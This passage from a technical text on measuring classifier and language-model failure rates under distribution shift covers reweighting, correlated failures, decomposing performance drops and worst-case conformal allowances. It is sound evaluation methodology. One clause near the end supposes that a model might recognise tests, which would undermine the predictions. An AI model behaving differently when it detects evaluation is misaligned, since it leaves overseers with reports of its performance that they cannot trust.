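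*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when families differ in size, using the average size is a reasonable approximation. If the weights are unrelated to the families and the outcomes, the evaluator can apply the corrections for weighting and family size together. In the running example, weighting reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 tests to about 8,300. If the tests also come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, it falls to about 4,400.

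Dependence does the most harm among the few prompts with large weights. If five type A prompts fail independently, there is a 33% chance that none of them fails. If all five share a template and always give the same result, that chance is 80%.

Deployment failures can also occur together, for instance when many copies of an agent read the same faulty web page. Suppose a shared fault occurs on one day in 500 and makes every run that day fail. The long-run failure rate is 0.2%, but 30 days of testing have a 94% chance of missing the fault, however many runs the evaluator does each day.

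### Grading a small deployment sample

A graded random sample from deployment reflects both changes in the inputs and changes in the chance of failure on a given input. Suppose the reweighted estimate is 2%, with little sampling error, but 25 of 500 graded deployment prompts lead to failures. The sample's failure rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

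Checking a predicted failure rate takes more grading when failures are rare. If reweighting predicts a rate of 0.1% but the true rate is 0.2%, a sample of 10,000 prompts contains 20 failures on average instead of the predicted 10. An evaluator who treats 16 or more failures as a warning has an 84% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when the prediction is right. The result applies only to the period and settings sampled, and an attacker may change tactics the next day.

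### Separating the causes of a performance drop

Once there are graded examples from both testing and deployment, the evaluator can investigate why the failure rate changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare failure chances on a shared distribution, S, made up of inputs that are reasonably common in both. Its density is proportional to p · q/(p + q). The change in the failure rate is the sum of three terms:

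- E_S[f_P] − E_P[f_P], the effect of moving from test inputs to the shared ones;
- E_S[f_Q − f_P], the effect of changed failure chances on the shared inputs;
- E_Q[f_Q] − E_S[f_Q], the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the full deployment mix.

The middle term uses only shared inputs because f_P is undefined for inputs that testing could never produce. To estimate this term, the evaluator trains a classifier to distinguish test inputs from deployment inputs, using equal numbers of each. Each test result is then weighted by the classifier's probability that its input came from deployment, and each deployment result by the probability that its input came from testing. These weights never exceed 1 before rescaling, so they are usually much less extreme than density ratios.

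The following illustrative system has a failure rate of 1.8% in testing and 8% in deployment.

| Kind of prompt | Share of tests | Share of deployment | Failure chance in testing | Failure chance in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 5% | 9% |
| New | 0% | 20% | Unknown | 20% |

The shared distribution is two-thirds easy prompts and one-third hard ones. Moving from the test mix to this distribution raises the failure rate from 1.8% to 2.33%. Replacing the test failure chances with the deployment ones raises it to 3.67%, and moving to the full deployment mix raises it to 8%. The plain importance-weighted estimate is only 2.4%.

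Cai and colleagues tried the method on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was 61% accurate in Maryland, and using the method, they attributed much of the drop in accuracy to a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. Adding it and retraining on West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. A missing input feature can therefore make the failure chance appear to change.

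In another test, the training data over-represented people aged 25 or under. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to the input mix, and retraining with weights raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the researchers needed new data from older people.

The average effect can be small because large changes cancel out, for example if the system gets much worse for one group and much better for another. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore describes a method that first searches for subgroups with large drops in performance, then looks for the features responsible.

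### Reweighting with a worst-case allowance

An evaluator without graded deployment data can correct for the input mix and assume a limit on how much the failure chances have changed. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, do this for weighted conformal prediction. They weight the calibration scores as usual, then raise the target coverage to allow for the worst change within the limit.

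The simplest limit is that no event's probability, given the input, changes by more than ρ (a limit on total variation distance). The failure rate can then rise by at most ρ, so a developer who allows 5% failures and sets ρ to 1 percentage point should calibrate for 4%. If ρ is at least as large as the allowed failure rate, the only way to guarantee that rate is to return every possible answer.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, work out the allowance for other measures of change, including the chi-squared divergence. If the failure rate is e before the change, and the divergence is at most χ², the rate can rise to

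e + √(χ² · e(1 − e))

If success and failure are the only two outcomes, moving the failure rate from e to z gives a divergence of (z − e)²/(e(1 − e)). Setting this equal to χ² gives the formula. If χ² is 0.01, a rate of 3% can rise to 4.7%, and a rate of 0.1% can rise to 0.42%. Rare failures can therefore become several times more common even when χ² is small.

The table shows the target weighted failure rate under different limits. In the "at most triple" row, the target is the allowed rate divided by three.

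| Limit on changes for any given input | To allow 5% failures | To allow 0.1% failures |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 0.1% |
| Failure chance rises by at most 0.05 points | 4.95% | 0.05% |
| Failure chance rises by at most 1 point | 4% | Not possible |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 0.01 | 3.2% | 0.008% |
| Failure chance at most triples | 1.7% | 0.033% |

Cauchois and colleagues put a single limit on the whole change, including the change in input mix, so they need no density ratios. The result can be very cautious. In the running example, the input shift alone has a chi-squared divergence of 0.20. With the limit set at that value, the formula gives a worst case of 0.65% for a test failure rate of 0.02%, which is three times the true deployment rate. In simulations by Ai and Ren where both inputs and outcomes shifted, the single-limit method often returned infinitely wide intervals.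 Weighted conformal prediction without an allowance missed its 90% coverage target, while combining weights with the correct allowance gave almost exactly 90%.

The limit is hard to choose. Ai and Ren suggest estimating it from a small graded deployment sample, or showing how the prediction sets grow as the limit increases. A small sample can reveal a change in the average failure rate, but it may miss a large change on a rare kind of input. Cauchois and colleagues look for parts of the calibration data where coverage is poor and choose a limit large enough to correct for it. This assumes that future changes will resemble the variation already in the data, which may be false if the model recognises tests or its settings change.

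The evaluator can also ask how large a change would reverse the decision. If the reweighted estimate is 0.05% and the limit is 0.1%, failures would have to become twice as common. Changes of that size do happen. When researchers rebuilt the test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks using the original procedures, the models' error rates rose by 50% to 100%, according to work cited by Cauchois and colleagues.
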